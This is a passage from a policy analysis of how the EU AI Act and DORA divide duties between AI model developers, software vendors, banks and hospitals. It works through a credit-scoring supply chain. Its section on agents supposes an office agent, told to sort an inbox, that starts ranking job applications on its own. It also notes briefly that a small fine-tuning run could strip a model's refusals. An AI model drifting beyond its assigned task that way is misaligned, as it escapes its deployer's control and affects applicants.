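- the model's architecture, its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and the forms of input and output it handles;
- the tools, infrastructure and instructions a company needs to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the training and testing data, and how the developer selected and cleaned them.

Many open-source models are exempt.

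The documentation must let the German firm understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to meet its own duties. That could help with the fault in the example, since the developer's testers know that the model understates irregular incomes, and this is surely a limitation. But the documentation does not have to include error rates on particular tasks, and the Act sets no fixed deadline for adding a newly discovered fault. A developer could write that the model is "less reliable on tables of figures" and argue that this was enough. The German firm would then know to test tables, but not how far the model understates freelancers' incomes.

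The Act adds duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities. Most of this work involves only the developer and the AI Office. The German firm benefits if the model is safer, but it has no right to the results of this work.

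### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The German firm might fine-tune the model on old loan files. The Act's recitals mention that companies may modify a model into a new one, but the Act does not state when this makes them its provider. The European Commission proposed that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

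For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations are enough to train a model with 400 billion parameters on about 4.2 trillion tokens.

The German firm has 100,000 loan files of about 5,000 tokens each. It runs the model through them three times, for a total of 1.5 billion tokens.

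| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 4.2 trillion | 10²⁵ | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 1.4 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 loan files | 1.5 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 0.036% |

The firm is below the threshold by a factor of more than 900 and would need about 93 million loan files to reach it. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the test in effect compares the amount of text in the two training runs. The Commission chose a relative threshold to avoid discouraging companies from adapting small models.

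The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently meet the test, but it expects the number to grow as companies use more computing power to modify models. Companies that continue the original training on a very large new dataset are the most likely to meet it. A company that fine-tunes a model through the developer's own interface may not count as the modifier, because the Commission treats control of the model's weights (its trained parameters) as an important factor in deciding who made the change.

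If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, its threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. So if a developer trains a model just under the 10²⁵ line and keeps the figure secret, the modifier's threshold falls about a hundredfold, to 3.3 × 10²². The German firm could pass that with a million loan files instead of 100,000, and would then be a provider because the developer kept the figure secret.

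A modifier that does pass the test has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties.

The test's main weakness is that the amount of computing used is a better measure of effort than of danger. A short fine-tuning run could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests using a tiny fraction of the threshold. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the Act's computing thresholds in general may soon be a poor guide to risk as fine-tuning, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) and specialised small models improve. Still, the one-third figure is only an indicator, and the Commission could find a significant change below it.

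### Three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system

The German firm is far from being a model provider, but it became the provider of a high-risk system when it sold its credit scorer under its own name. Article 25 deals with companies that start out in another role, usually as a deployer, and do something that makes them the provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on the Commission's help site for the Act, gives the version in force since July 2026. A company becomes the provider in three situations:

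- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The French bank would do this if it offered the German scorer to smaller lenders as its own product. The companies can agree by contract to divide the work differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. The bank might connect the scorer to applicants' social media accounts.
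- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. The bank might have a general office chatbot rank loan applicants.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale) and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A bank that made such a change to a vendor's system would have to run a risk management process, write technical documentation and monitor the system for as long as people use it. It would need a compliance team for the product, even if it had expected only to read the vendor's manual.

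### What the first provider owes, and its way out

When the bank becomes the provider, the German firm stops being the provider of that specific system. It has to cooperate closely with the bank and give it the information, technical access and help that the bank needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added a list of what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation good enough to assess whether the system complies;
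- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, for example to test and validate the system.

The second item is the Act's closest equivalent to the warning about freelancers' incomes. A first provider that knew of the fault would have to tell the new provider about it. However, the list applies only when somebody takes over a *system* in one of the three ways. The German firm bought access to a model and built its own system on it, so it has to rely on the vaguer documentation duty in Article 53. If it had built the scorer on the developer's finished chatbot instead, the developer would have had to tell it about the failure modes, even if the underlying technology were identical.

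The first provider can also opt out by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The maker of a general chatbot can do this, but the German firm cannot, because its scorer was high-risk from the start. Read literally, the opt-out cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role. But the rest of the provision mentions only the duty to cooperate, so a court would probably limit the opt-out to that duty.

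The opt-out might remove much of the duty. A chatbot company can easily opt out by adding a sentence to its terms of use, and if every such company does, those who build high-risk tools on general chatbots will have all the duties of a provider and no right to help under this paragraph. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, asks whether a vendor should also need technical safeguards to back up that sentence. He also points out that the Act does not seem to require a modifier to tell the original provider what it has done. A vendor with thousands of customers could therefore owe cooperation to a company without knowing it.

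### The written agreement with suppliers

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must specify in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give. These terms must reflect the current state of the art and be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of free and open-source general-purpose models are not.

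A contract could give the German firm what Article 53 does not, for example by requiring the Irish subsidiary to report newly found faults within five days and to supply error rates on bank statements. But the Act does not set these terms, so the firm has to negotiate them with a much larger company. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms.

The article also has no opt-out like the one for first providers. Schnurr notes that this leaves unclear whether a vendor that has excluded high-risk use still owes a written agreement when a customer builds its system into a high-risk product. The wording requires one, but in practice the customer would be asking for help with a use that its contract forbids, and would probably lose access to the system rather than get an agreement.

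Another difficulty is that the article mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and each supplier. If the firm bought the model through a cloud marketplace or inside another company's software, it might have no contract with the developer and might not know who the developer was. A companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), recommends passing information along the existing contracts, with each company asking its own supplier.

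That is more practical, but it adds steps at which a message can stop. If the developer warned the German firm directly, a warning to São Paulo would pass through three links instead of four, and at the invented rate of nine in ten per link, its chance of arriving would rise from about 66% to about 73%. A firm that uses one or two important models has good reason to ask their developers to contact it directly, even if it gets everything else through the chain.

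### Which rules apply now

The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. The July amendment kept that date for all provisions except those with their own dates, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Many of the rules in this section have their own dates.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of model providers, including Article 53 | 2 August 2025 |
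| The same duties for models on the market before that date | 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before that date | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's FAQ gives the dates for models and states that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the transparency dates, and Leaseurope (2026), the federation of European leasing companies, gives those for high-risk systems. Article 25 is in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so it does not apply until December 2027 for a credit scorer and August 2028 for a medical device.

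For the next year, the developer has to document its model for the German firm, but the firm cannot yet use Article 25 to get a written agreement. The delay may last longer for older products. Modulos (2026), a company that sells AI compliance software, explains that high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that buys the scorer in 2026 and doesn't change its design could use it for years without the new duties, which gives vendors a reason to sell early and avoid major changes. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, depending on the case.

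### A recruiting tool built on a general assistant

Schnurr's first paper tests the rules on several cases from practice. In one, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has written a prompt and given the system a new purpose without altering it technically. Because that purpose, recruitment, is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

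That result seems right, since the company chose the purpose and is the only one that can test the tool on its own applicants. The case is harder if the company gives the assistant to all its staff without deciding to build a recruiting tool. HR staff read applications themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs and others to compare candidates' skills and degrees. If a summary is enough to make the company a provider, many employers will become providers by accident, but if only a formal decision counts, an employer could avoid the duties by letting the assistant rank candidates and never recording a decision to use it that way.

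In Schnurr's retailer example, the question is instead whether the company has substantially modified the system. The retailer buys a system that screens applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to assess its own employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification. He is less sure about smaller changes, such as using the system for every job the company advertises or lowering the cut-off score through the vendor's own settings.

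Changes that the vendor foresaw in its original assessment do not count. If the vendor assesses the system for all job levels and a range of cut-off scores, it does more work at the start, but its customers are free to adjust those settings. A narrower assessment saves the vendor money, but a customer that changes a setting might become the provider. Buyers would do well to read the assessment's scope before they sign.

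### Four hospital systems that feed one another

Another of Schnurr's cases is a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications after surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sounds an alarm if they deteriorate, using a more sensitive setting for those System A rated as high-risk. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

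The vendor of System A then releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose that it used to give an 80-year-old woman a 9% risk of dying within 30 days, and that the hospital treats anything above 8% as high-risk. The new, better estimate is 6%. She drops out of the high-risk group, System C relaxes its alarm, and the nurses hear about her falling blood pressure later than they would have before. The update improved System A and made System C worse for her, although nobody touched System C. (The percentages are invented.)

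System A's vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it was probably not a substantial modification. System C's vendor changed nothing. The two vendors may have no agreement with each other, because the hospital connected their products. The Act requires the hospital, as deployer, to monitor the systems and tell the provider if it has reason to think one presents a risk, but a slightly late alarm is hard to notice.

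One answer would be to treat the hospital as the provider of a single combined system. The hospital would then have to test the whole pathway, despite having little experience of certifying software. An easier step would be to use its purchase contracts, in which System A's vendor could promise to announce every recalibration before release and System C's vendor could state the range of risk scores on which it tested its alarm. The hospital would still need someone to check each recalibration against that range.

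### An agent that calls services with no contract

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often call outside services. Suppose the German firm adds an agent to its scorer. For each applicant, the agent looks up the average earnings in that person's trade on a free website and checks whether the income on the application is plausible. If the website then switches from gross to net earnings, its averages drop by about a third, and honest applicants appear to be overstating their income.

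Article 25(4) seems to require a written agreement with the website's owner, because the site supplies a service that a high-risk system uses. But the owner doesn't know that the system exists. Schnurr describes this problem in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. He explains that the open-source exemption doesn't solve it, because websites that are free to use rarely have an open-source licence. He proposes limiting the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, he argues, rules for high-risk AI could spread across ordinary digital services.

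Schnurr's reading is sensible for the website owner, and it leaves the German firm fully responsible for its scorer's accuracy. However, the firm gets no notice when the website changes. It can compensate by limiting the agent to approved services, paying for the most important ones and checking the others for sudden shifts in their figures. This makes the agent less flexible, but a credit scorer has little need to browse the web freely.

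Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent drifts into a high-risk use by itself. Suppose an office agent told to organise a manager's inbox starts ranking job applications by how promising they look. Article 25 is written for cases where someone changes the system's purpose, and here nobody did. Schnurr concludes that the provision fits such systems badly and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation that uses it. It seems better to give the employer most of the responsibility, because it decides which inboxes the agent can open. But the employer can restrict the agent sensibly only if the provider has disclosed that this behaviour is possible.

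### Incident reports that never reach the next company

Under the high-risk rules, reports of serious incidents go mostly to authorities. According to Meyers and colleagues, a deployer that detects a serious incident must immediately inform the system's provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must report it to the authorities within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths; serious damage to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

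In the chain, the bank would have to tell the German firm about a serious incident. These rules do not require the German firm to tell the developer, even if the model caused the incident. The developer has no specific duty to warn its other customers, even if its model has systemic risk and it must therefore track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.

The Act does not even require developers of models without systemic risk to report incidents to the authorities. Suppose a symptom-checking chatbot in Spain runs on a small model and is not classified as high-risk, and a user dies after following its advice. The chatbot's provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its product presents a risk. The model's developer has no incident duties under the Act, so if it learns of the death from the provider, it may investigate and find the flaw without telling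 forty other companies that use the same model in their products.

Meyers and colleagues suggest that legislators may have wanted to spare smaller developers from monitoring all their customers' products, and to leave reporting to companies that can tell whether the model or the product failed. That is a good reason not to make developers search for incidents, but it does not explain why a developer that already knows about one is allowed not to report it.

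Two other duties fill part of the gap. The developer must keep its Article 53 documentation up to date, which may mean adding a limitation that an incident revealed, though the documentation need not mention the incident. A written agreement under Article 25(4) can also require incident notices, but only for high-risk systems. The Commission could designate the model as having systemic risk, but the developer would then report incidents to the AI Office, not to the forty companies.

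The fault with freelancers' incomes might never qualify as a serious incident, because nobody has died and a wrongly refused loan breaches fundamental rights rules only in some circumstances, such as when the errors amount to unlawful discrimination against an ethnic group. When an ordinary error leads to wrongly refused loans, the companies depend on their contracts.

### How firm the duties should be

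Schnurr argues for flexible guidance in both papers. AI companies update their products constantly, and if too many changes count as substantial, they may put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. Suppliers that fear open-ended requests for information may refuse to serve hospitals or banks, and patients would lose useful tools. He wants the AI Office to publish worked examples and lists of the information each high-risk duty requires, as one of several ways to comply. He also suggests periodically checking the combined effect of small updates, so that a system does not drift far from its original assessment.

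The Centre on Regulation in Europe, the think tank that published the papers, received support or input for the series from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are not responsible for its content. However, Microsoft sells AI services to other businesses, so it would benefit from the proposal to limit suppliers' duties to direct contracts.

The best argument for firmer duties comes from Schnurr's concessions in the same work that differences in power and information may keep companies from settling everything by contract, and that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when companies need it most. At that point the developer's lawyers are thinking about lawsuits. The German firm could not easily have predicted which fault the contract needed to cover, and it may have had to accept the developer's standard terms anyway.

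Meyers and colleagues argue that it makes sense to give one company the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, because that avoids duplicate work. After that, they argue, every company in the chain should have to share what the others need to meet their duties and resolve incidents. They would leave the details to general principles and guidance.

Their distinction is a good basis for combining the two approaches. Flexible guidance suits documentation before release, which varies greatly between, say, a recruiting tool and an anaesthesia system. Incident notices are simpler, so legislators could require any model provider that learns of a serious incident involving its model to tell the companies that build on it, and require those companies to report such incidents to the provider. A provider with thousands of customers could send them all the same notice, describing the failure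 without revealing how it built the model. If the notice would help attackers exploit a weakness, the provider could tell the AI Office first and its customers once it had a fix, as software companies often do with security flaws.

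## DORA: duties that banks must pass to their technology suppliers

Under the AI Act, the German firm has to wait until December 2027 for a written agreement with its own suppliers, but the French bank already needs one with the German firm under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA has applied since January 2025 and governs how EU financial firms manage technology risk, including risk from suppliers. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) services, broadly defined as digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. Both the credit scorer and online access to the US developer's model fit that definition.

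DORA places nearly all its duties on the financial firm. Under the regulation (EUR-Lex), a bank that buys technology from a supplier remains fully responsible for complying with financial law. The bank may use only suppliers that meet appropriate information security standards, and the contract must include certain terms. A supplier can legally refuse those terms, but EU banks then cannot buy from it.

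How well this works depends on how much the supplier needs banks. The German firm makes credit-scoring systems, so lenders are its whole market. The US developer also sells to schools, shops and software companies, and could easily do without a bank that insists on inspecting its offices.

### What the bank checks before it signs

The bank has to decide whether the scorer supports a "critical or important function", because the stricter rules apply only to those functions. A function qualifies if its disruption would materially damage the bank's finances or the continuity of its services, or if "defective" performance would materially damage the bank's compliance with financial services law. A bank that decides most of its consumer loans with the scorer would find it hard to argue that the function doesn't qualify. If loan officers use the scorer as a second opinion, the bank might reasonably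 conclude that the function doesn't qualify, but it would then have much weaker rights against its suppliers.

Article 28 also requires the bank to check that the supplier is suitable, look for conflicts of interest and identify the risks of the contract, including concentration risk. For concentration risk, Article 29 requires the bank to consider whether it could easily replace the supplier, and whether it already relies on the same supplier, or a closely connected one, for other critical functions.

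This kind of dependence is easy to miss with AI. Suppose the bank's customer service chatbot comes from a Dutch company that uses the same US developer's model. The bank has contracts with two unconnected suppliers, but if that model failed, both products would stop. In late 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks, as Paperjam reported in *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*.

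The bank then enters the contract in a register of all its ICT contracts, marking those that support critical functions. It must show the register to its supervisor on request, report new arrangements at least once a year, and inform the supervisor in good time when it plans a contract for a critical function.

### The clauses a supplier has to accept

Article 30 lists the terms that the contract must contain. Every ICT contract needs the terms in the first list:

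- a full description of the service, including whether the supplier may subcontract critical parts of it;
- the countries where the supplier will provide the service and process the data;
- help with ICT incidents, free or at a price agreed in advance;
- full cooperation with the bank's supervisors;
- rights to end the contract, with minimum notice periods.

If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract also needs these:

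- precise performance targets;
- notice of any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to meet them;
- contingency plans that the supplier has tested, and suitable security;
- cooperation with the bank's simulated cyberattacks, if it has to run them;
- unrestricted access, inspection and audit for the bank and its supervisor;
- a transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves to another.

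Audit rights are the hardest of these to obtain. In 2025 banks were still struggling to get the audit rights that DORA requires, according to WatersTechnology's *DORA delay leaves EU banks fighting for their audit rights*. Suppliers reasonably object that an inspector from one bank might see another customer's data. DORA therefore lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other clients' rights. The bank might rely on an independent auditor's report that the supplier shares with all its customers. That works for security controls, which are much the same for every customer, but the bank would learn little from the report about how the model reads French bank statements.

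The exit clause has a similar weakness for AI. The bank must have a tested plan for replacing the scorer, but if the fault is in the underlying model, switching to another vendor that uses the same model would not fix it.

### Does the contract cover the warning about freelancers?

In the example, the developer's testers know that the model understates irregular incomes, so a freelancer who averages 3,000 euros a month appears to earn 1,900. DORA's incident rules probably do not cover this error. DORA defines an "ICT-related incident" as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services, but in this case every system is running normally and nobody has broken in. A lawyer could argue that wrong income figures damage the integrity of the bank's data, but DORA was clearly written with outages and cyberattacks in mind.

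The performance targets are more useful. DORA requires precise targets for critical functions but lets the parties decide what to measure. If the contract covers only uptime, a scorer that is available 99.9% of the time could meet the target even if it is wrong about every freelancer. The contract could instead require the scorer to estimate income to within 10% for at least 95% of applicants. The German firm could still meet that target despite the 37% error for the freelancer. If freelancers are only 4% of applicants, the scorer could get all of them wrong, get everyone else right and still reach 96%.

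The bank needs a separate target for freelancers, and for any other group whose records look unusual. The German firm would then have to warn the bank once it knew of a fault that threatened one of those targets. This is probably the best tool the laws in the chain give the bank today, but it works only if someone at the bank thinks of freelancers before signing the contract.

DORA does less to ensure that banks warn their suppliers. A bank that suffers a major ICT-related incident must report it to its supervisor, and supervisors share anonymised information about threats with the industry. The mandatory clauses do not require the bank to tell the German firm about a fault it finds, although it would normally do so to get the fault repaired.

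### Where the bank loses sight of the developer

When a supplier subcontracts part of a critical service, the bank also has to follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025). It came into force on 22 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), a legal blog. The bank has to decide whether to allow subcontracting at all. In the example it has little choice, because the scorer does not work without the developer's model. It may sign only after it has assessed that several conditions hold, among them:

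- the German firm can identify all the subcontractors that support the critical function, and tell the bank who they are;
- the firm's contracts with them allow the bank to meet its own legal duties;
- the subcontractor gives the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access and inspection as the German firm does;
- the German firm and the bank both have the staff and expertise to monitor the risks.

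The contract must make the German firm responsible for what its subcontractors provide. It must also require the firm to include security standards, contingency plans and reporting duties in its subcontracts. The law requires banks to use these flow-down clauses, which companies in other industries use by choice.

Applied to the chain, the rules produce this result:

| Tier | Company | What the bank can rely on |
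|---|---|---|
| 1 | German software firm | All the mandatory clauses, in the bank's own contract |
| 2 | Irish subsidiary | Access and audit rights, which the German firm has to obtain |
| 3 | US developer | Its name and location; further rights only if the Irish subsidiary obtains them |
| 4 | US cloud company | The same as for the developer, plus direct supervision if it is a critical provider |

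The bank can no longer oversee the developer at the third tier of the supply chain. The German firm can contract only with the Irish subsidiary, but the US parent holds the test results and incident logs. An auditor the bank sent to Dublin would find customer contracts and a sales team, not those records.

The rules could be read to cover the developer too. Under the recitals, banks should identify the whole chain and concentrate on the subcontractors that "effectively underpin" a critical service, and no company underpins a credit scorer more than the developer of its model. On this reading, the developer should also grant audit rights. However, the clauses describe contracts between the supplier and its own subcontractors, and the German firm has no contract with the developer.

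The history of the regulation supports the narrower reading. The European supervisory authorities' draft included an article on monitoring the subcontracting chain. According to Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2025/532*, the Commission rejected the draft in January 2025 because that article went beyond what DORA allowed the regulation to cover, and adopted the text without it in March. DORA itself still requires the bank to assess whether a long chain weakens its ability to monitor a service. The bank's supervisor could fairly ask why it knows so little about the developer whose model helps decide who gets a loan. The simplest remedy would be for the developer to sign the access and warning clauses alongside its subsidiary.

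The rules on changes also have a gap. The German firm must announce material changes to its subcontracting in time for the bank to assess them, and may not make them until the bank has approved or the objection period has passed. If it goes ahead despite an objection, the contract may allow the bank to terminate. These rules would cover a switch to another developer's model, but probably not a new version of the same model, since the subcontractor and the contract stay the same. For an AI product, the new version may be the bigger change, because it can introduce a fault such as the one with freelancers' incomes. The bank can deal with this by including model updates in its notice clause.

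The developer could also drop out of the chain if the German firm ran an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on its own servers. The developer would then provide no ongoing service, so it would probably not be a subcontractor under DORA, and the bank could hold only the German firm responsible.

### Suppliers inside the bank's own group

Large banks often get technology from a sister company that runs computer systems for the whole group. DORA treats that company as a third-party supplier, so the bank needs a written contract with it containing the same mandatory clauses as a contract with an outside supplier. This applies even though, under company law, the bank could rely on their common owner to control the sister company. DORA also treats a group company that works as a subcontractor like any other subcontractor.

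DORA makes some allowance for common ownership. Supervisors cannot designate a technology company that mainly serves its own financial group as a critical provider, because they already monitor risk across the group. When a bank assesses a subcontractor, it may also consider whether the two belong to the same group. Neither allowance helps the US developer and its Irish subsidiary, which sell to customers outside their group.

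Buying through the group can make the developer harder to see. If the bank's technology subsidiary bought the scorer and supplied it to the bank, the subsidiary would be the first tier, the German firm the second, the Irish company the third and the US developer the fourth, although the product would be the same.

The Brazilian subsidiary has no direct duties under DORA. *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, an official EUR-Lex summary, explains that the law covers financial entities that the EU regulates, whereas Brazilian authorities supervise this subsidiary. But the French bank must keep its register of contracts for the group as well as for itself, and where relevant must apply its strategy on supplier risk to the group. It therefore needs to know what technology the Brazilian subsidiary buys and which critical functions depend on it.

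The delegated regulation requires the parent to apply the subcontracting conditions consistently "in all financial entities that are part of the group". It does not specify whether this includes a foreign bank that no EU authority licenses. A cautious parent would include such a bank, since a failure there would affect the group's accounts whether or not the rule covers it.

The subsidiary gains few rights from these duties, because it logs in through the French bank's account and the German firm owes its notices and help with incidents to the bank. In practice the bank has become its subsidiary's technology supplier, perhaps without a written contract between them. The bank could solve much of the problem by having the German firm promise the same warnings to every group company that uses the scorer, which French contract law allows.

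### How supervisors chose the first 19 critical providers

A single bank has little influence over a cloud company that serves thousands of customers, and many banks may depend on the same one. Suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report on DORA incidents, as Walker reported in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). The supervisors concluded that technology risk in finance is highly interconnected and international. The share may understate the problem, because a bank can't trace a failure to a distant subcontractor it doesn't know exists. The figure is also weak evidence about AI faults such as the one in the example, which a bank would probably not report as an incident.

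DORA also puts the most important suppliers under direct oversight by the three European supervisory authorities, which are the European Banking Authority, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities. They published their first list of critical providers on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the selection. The authorities collected the registers that financial firms keep, worked with national supervisors to assess how critical each supplier was, notified the suppliers they had picked, and let them object before the final decision.

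DORA sets four criteria for the assessment:

- how badly a large failure of the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and size of its customers;
- how many systemically important institutions rely on it;
- how far financial firms rely on it for critical functions, directly or through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace.

If a supplier belongs to a corporate group, the authorities apply the criteria to the services of the whole group, so a company cannot stay off the list by spreading its bank customers across subsidiaries.

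The authorities chose 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA*, a law firm's commentary, describes them as a mix of large cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and financial technology specialists. It adds that some suppliers missing from the list arguably meet the criteria.

The authorities named different kinds of legal entity in different groups. For Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, they listed the European operations, as Rolfe notes in *EU designates 19 critical tech providers under DORA*. These are Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl in Luxembourg, and Google Cloud EMEA Limited and Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited in Ireland. For IBM and Bloomberg, they listed the American companies themselves.

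Designation also affects the bank's negotiations with critical providers. Morgan Lewis expects these providers to argue that, because a public authority now inspects them, their customers need fewer controls of their own. PwC Legal (2026) advises financial firms to check that their contracts with these providers cover access, audit and information sharing. This advice is sound, because oversight of the provider does not relieve the bank of any of its duties.

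### The rule that a critical provider needs an EU subsidiary

If the authorities designate a company from outside the EU, it has 12 months to set up a subsidiary in the Union. DORA words this as a duty on financial firms, which may use the company's services only if it meets this deadline. According to the recitals, the authorities need a subsidiary in the EU because they could not easily collect penalties abroad. The company may still run the service from anywhere and need not store data in the EU.

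The 12-month deadline for companies on the first list passed in November 2026. The supervisors do not appear to have announced whether every company met it, and no financial firm is known to have had to drop a supplier because of it. The deadline was probably not hard to meet, because the cloud companies listed through European subsidiaries were already inside the Union, and companies such as IBM have had European subsidiaries for decades.

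DORA also requires the authorities to update the list every year. They do not seem to have changed it in 2026. In March, a supervisor writing for the think tank Eurofi (2026) gave the number of companies as 19 and described the oversight as fully operational since January. Press reports in early December still referred to the previous year's 19 companies.

### How far supervisors can reach an American parent

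In January 2026, risk managers at financial firms doubted how much control EU regulators would have over foreign technology companies (Clancy and Pielichata, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, 2026). That control depends on which power the regulators use.

One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each critical provider. It can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations. If the provider does not comply with its demands for information or access, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of 100 billion euros, the maximum is about 2.7 million euros a day and 500 million in total.

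DORA refers to the turnover "of the critical ICT third-party service provider" and does not mention its group. If the provider is a European subsidiary with a turnover of 5 billion euros, a literal reading would reduce the maximum penalty to about 25 million euros. Article 101 of the AI Act also raises the question of whether group turnover counts, but under DORA the authorities could argue that it does, because they assess the whole group's services when they decide which providers are critical.

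If the Lead Overseer cannot get what it needs inside the Union, it can inspect premises elsewhere that the provider owns or uses to serve EU financial firms. This covers an American data centre that a Luxembourg subsidiary uses. The inspection must be necessary and directly related to those services, the provider must consent, and the country's authorities must not object. The overseer may enter the building, examine and copy records, and interview people who agree to it. It may not seal rooms or summon the company's representatives, which it can do inside the Union. If it cannot inspect the premises, it works with the documents it has and can take the lack of an inspection into account in its recommendations.

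The doubts about inspections are justified, because an American company can refuse an inspection in the United States and the US government can block one. In January the European authorities signed a cooperation agreement with the Bank of England and the other UK financial regulators. An equivalent agreement with American authorities would matter more, since the largest cloud companies are American.

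ESMA's November 2025 statement describes direct engagement with providers to check that they manage risk properly, but it does not explain what happens if a parent company refuses to take part. DORA puts pressure on the provider through its customers. The Lead Overseer's recommendations do not bind the provider, which has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. The overseer can make an inadequate explanation public. National supervisors then tell the banks about the risks, and a bank that ignores those risks may have to stop using the service, temporarily or permanently.

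That threat does not depend on anyone's consent or on American law, and it could cost a cloud company far more than the daily penalty. But supervisors may order banks to leave only as a last resort, and they must consider whether doing so would disrupt the banks themselves. Such an order would also be hard to carry out, since companies are on the list partly because banks cannot easily replace them. The threat is most credible where a bank could stop using one risky service and keep the rest. DORA allows partial suspension, so supervisors would probably start with that.

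In the chain, the US cloud company could be on the list while the developer whose model it runs is not. The overseer could then examine how the cloud company protects its machines and recommend against using a risky subcontractor outside the EU, but it would have no direct power to ask the developer how well the model reads bank statements.

### Paris, 2 December 2026: AI developers as critical providers

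The authorities may soon be able to oversee AI developers directly. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for critical providers in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. There is no timetable, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the current list of critical providers.

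A developer that sells to hundreds of banks, directly and through software firms, could face hundreds of audit requests, and might want official oversight in the hope that it would satisfy many of them. DORA lets suppliers apply to be designated for this oversight, and the authorities must decide within six months. A developer that applied in December 2026 would have its answer by June 2027. If it were designated and came from outside the EU, it would have until June 2028 to set up a subsidiary there. The developer in the example already has one in Ireland. It would have to pay fees that cover the cost of its oversight.

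If the authorities choose developers without waiting for applications, they will rely on the registers. DORA counts banks that depend on a supplier through subcontractors, so a developer whose model is inside fifty credit scorers could qualify even if no bank is a direct customer. But the authorities can see this dependence in the registers only if the banks have traced the chain. Because the authorities count a group's services together, a bank that recorded the Irish subsidiary as well as the German firm would help them identify the group, even if it recorded no company beyond those two, while a record of the German firm alone would not help.

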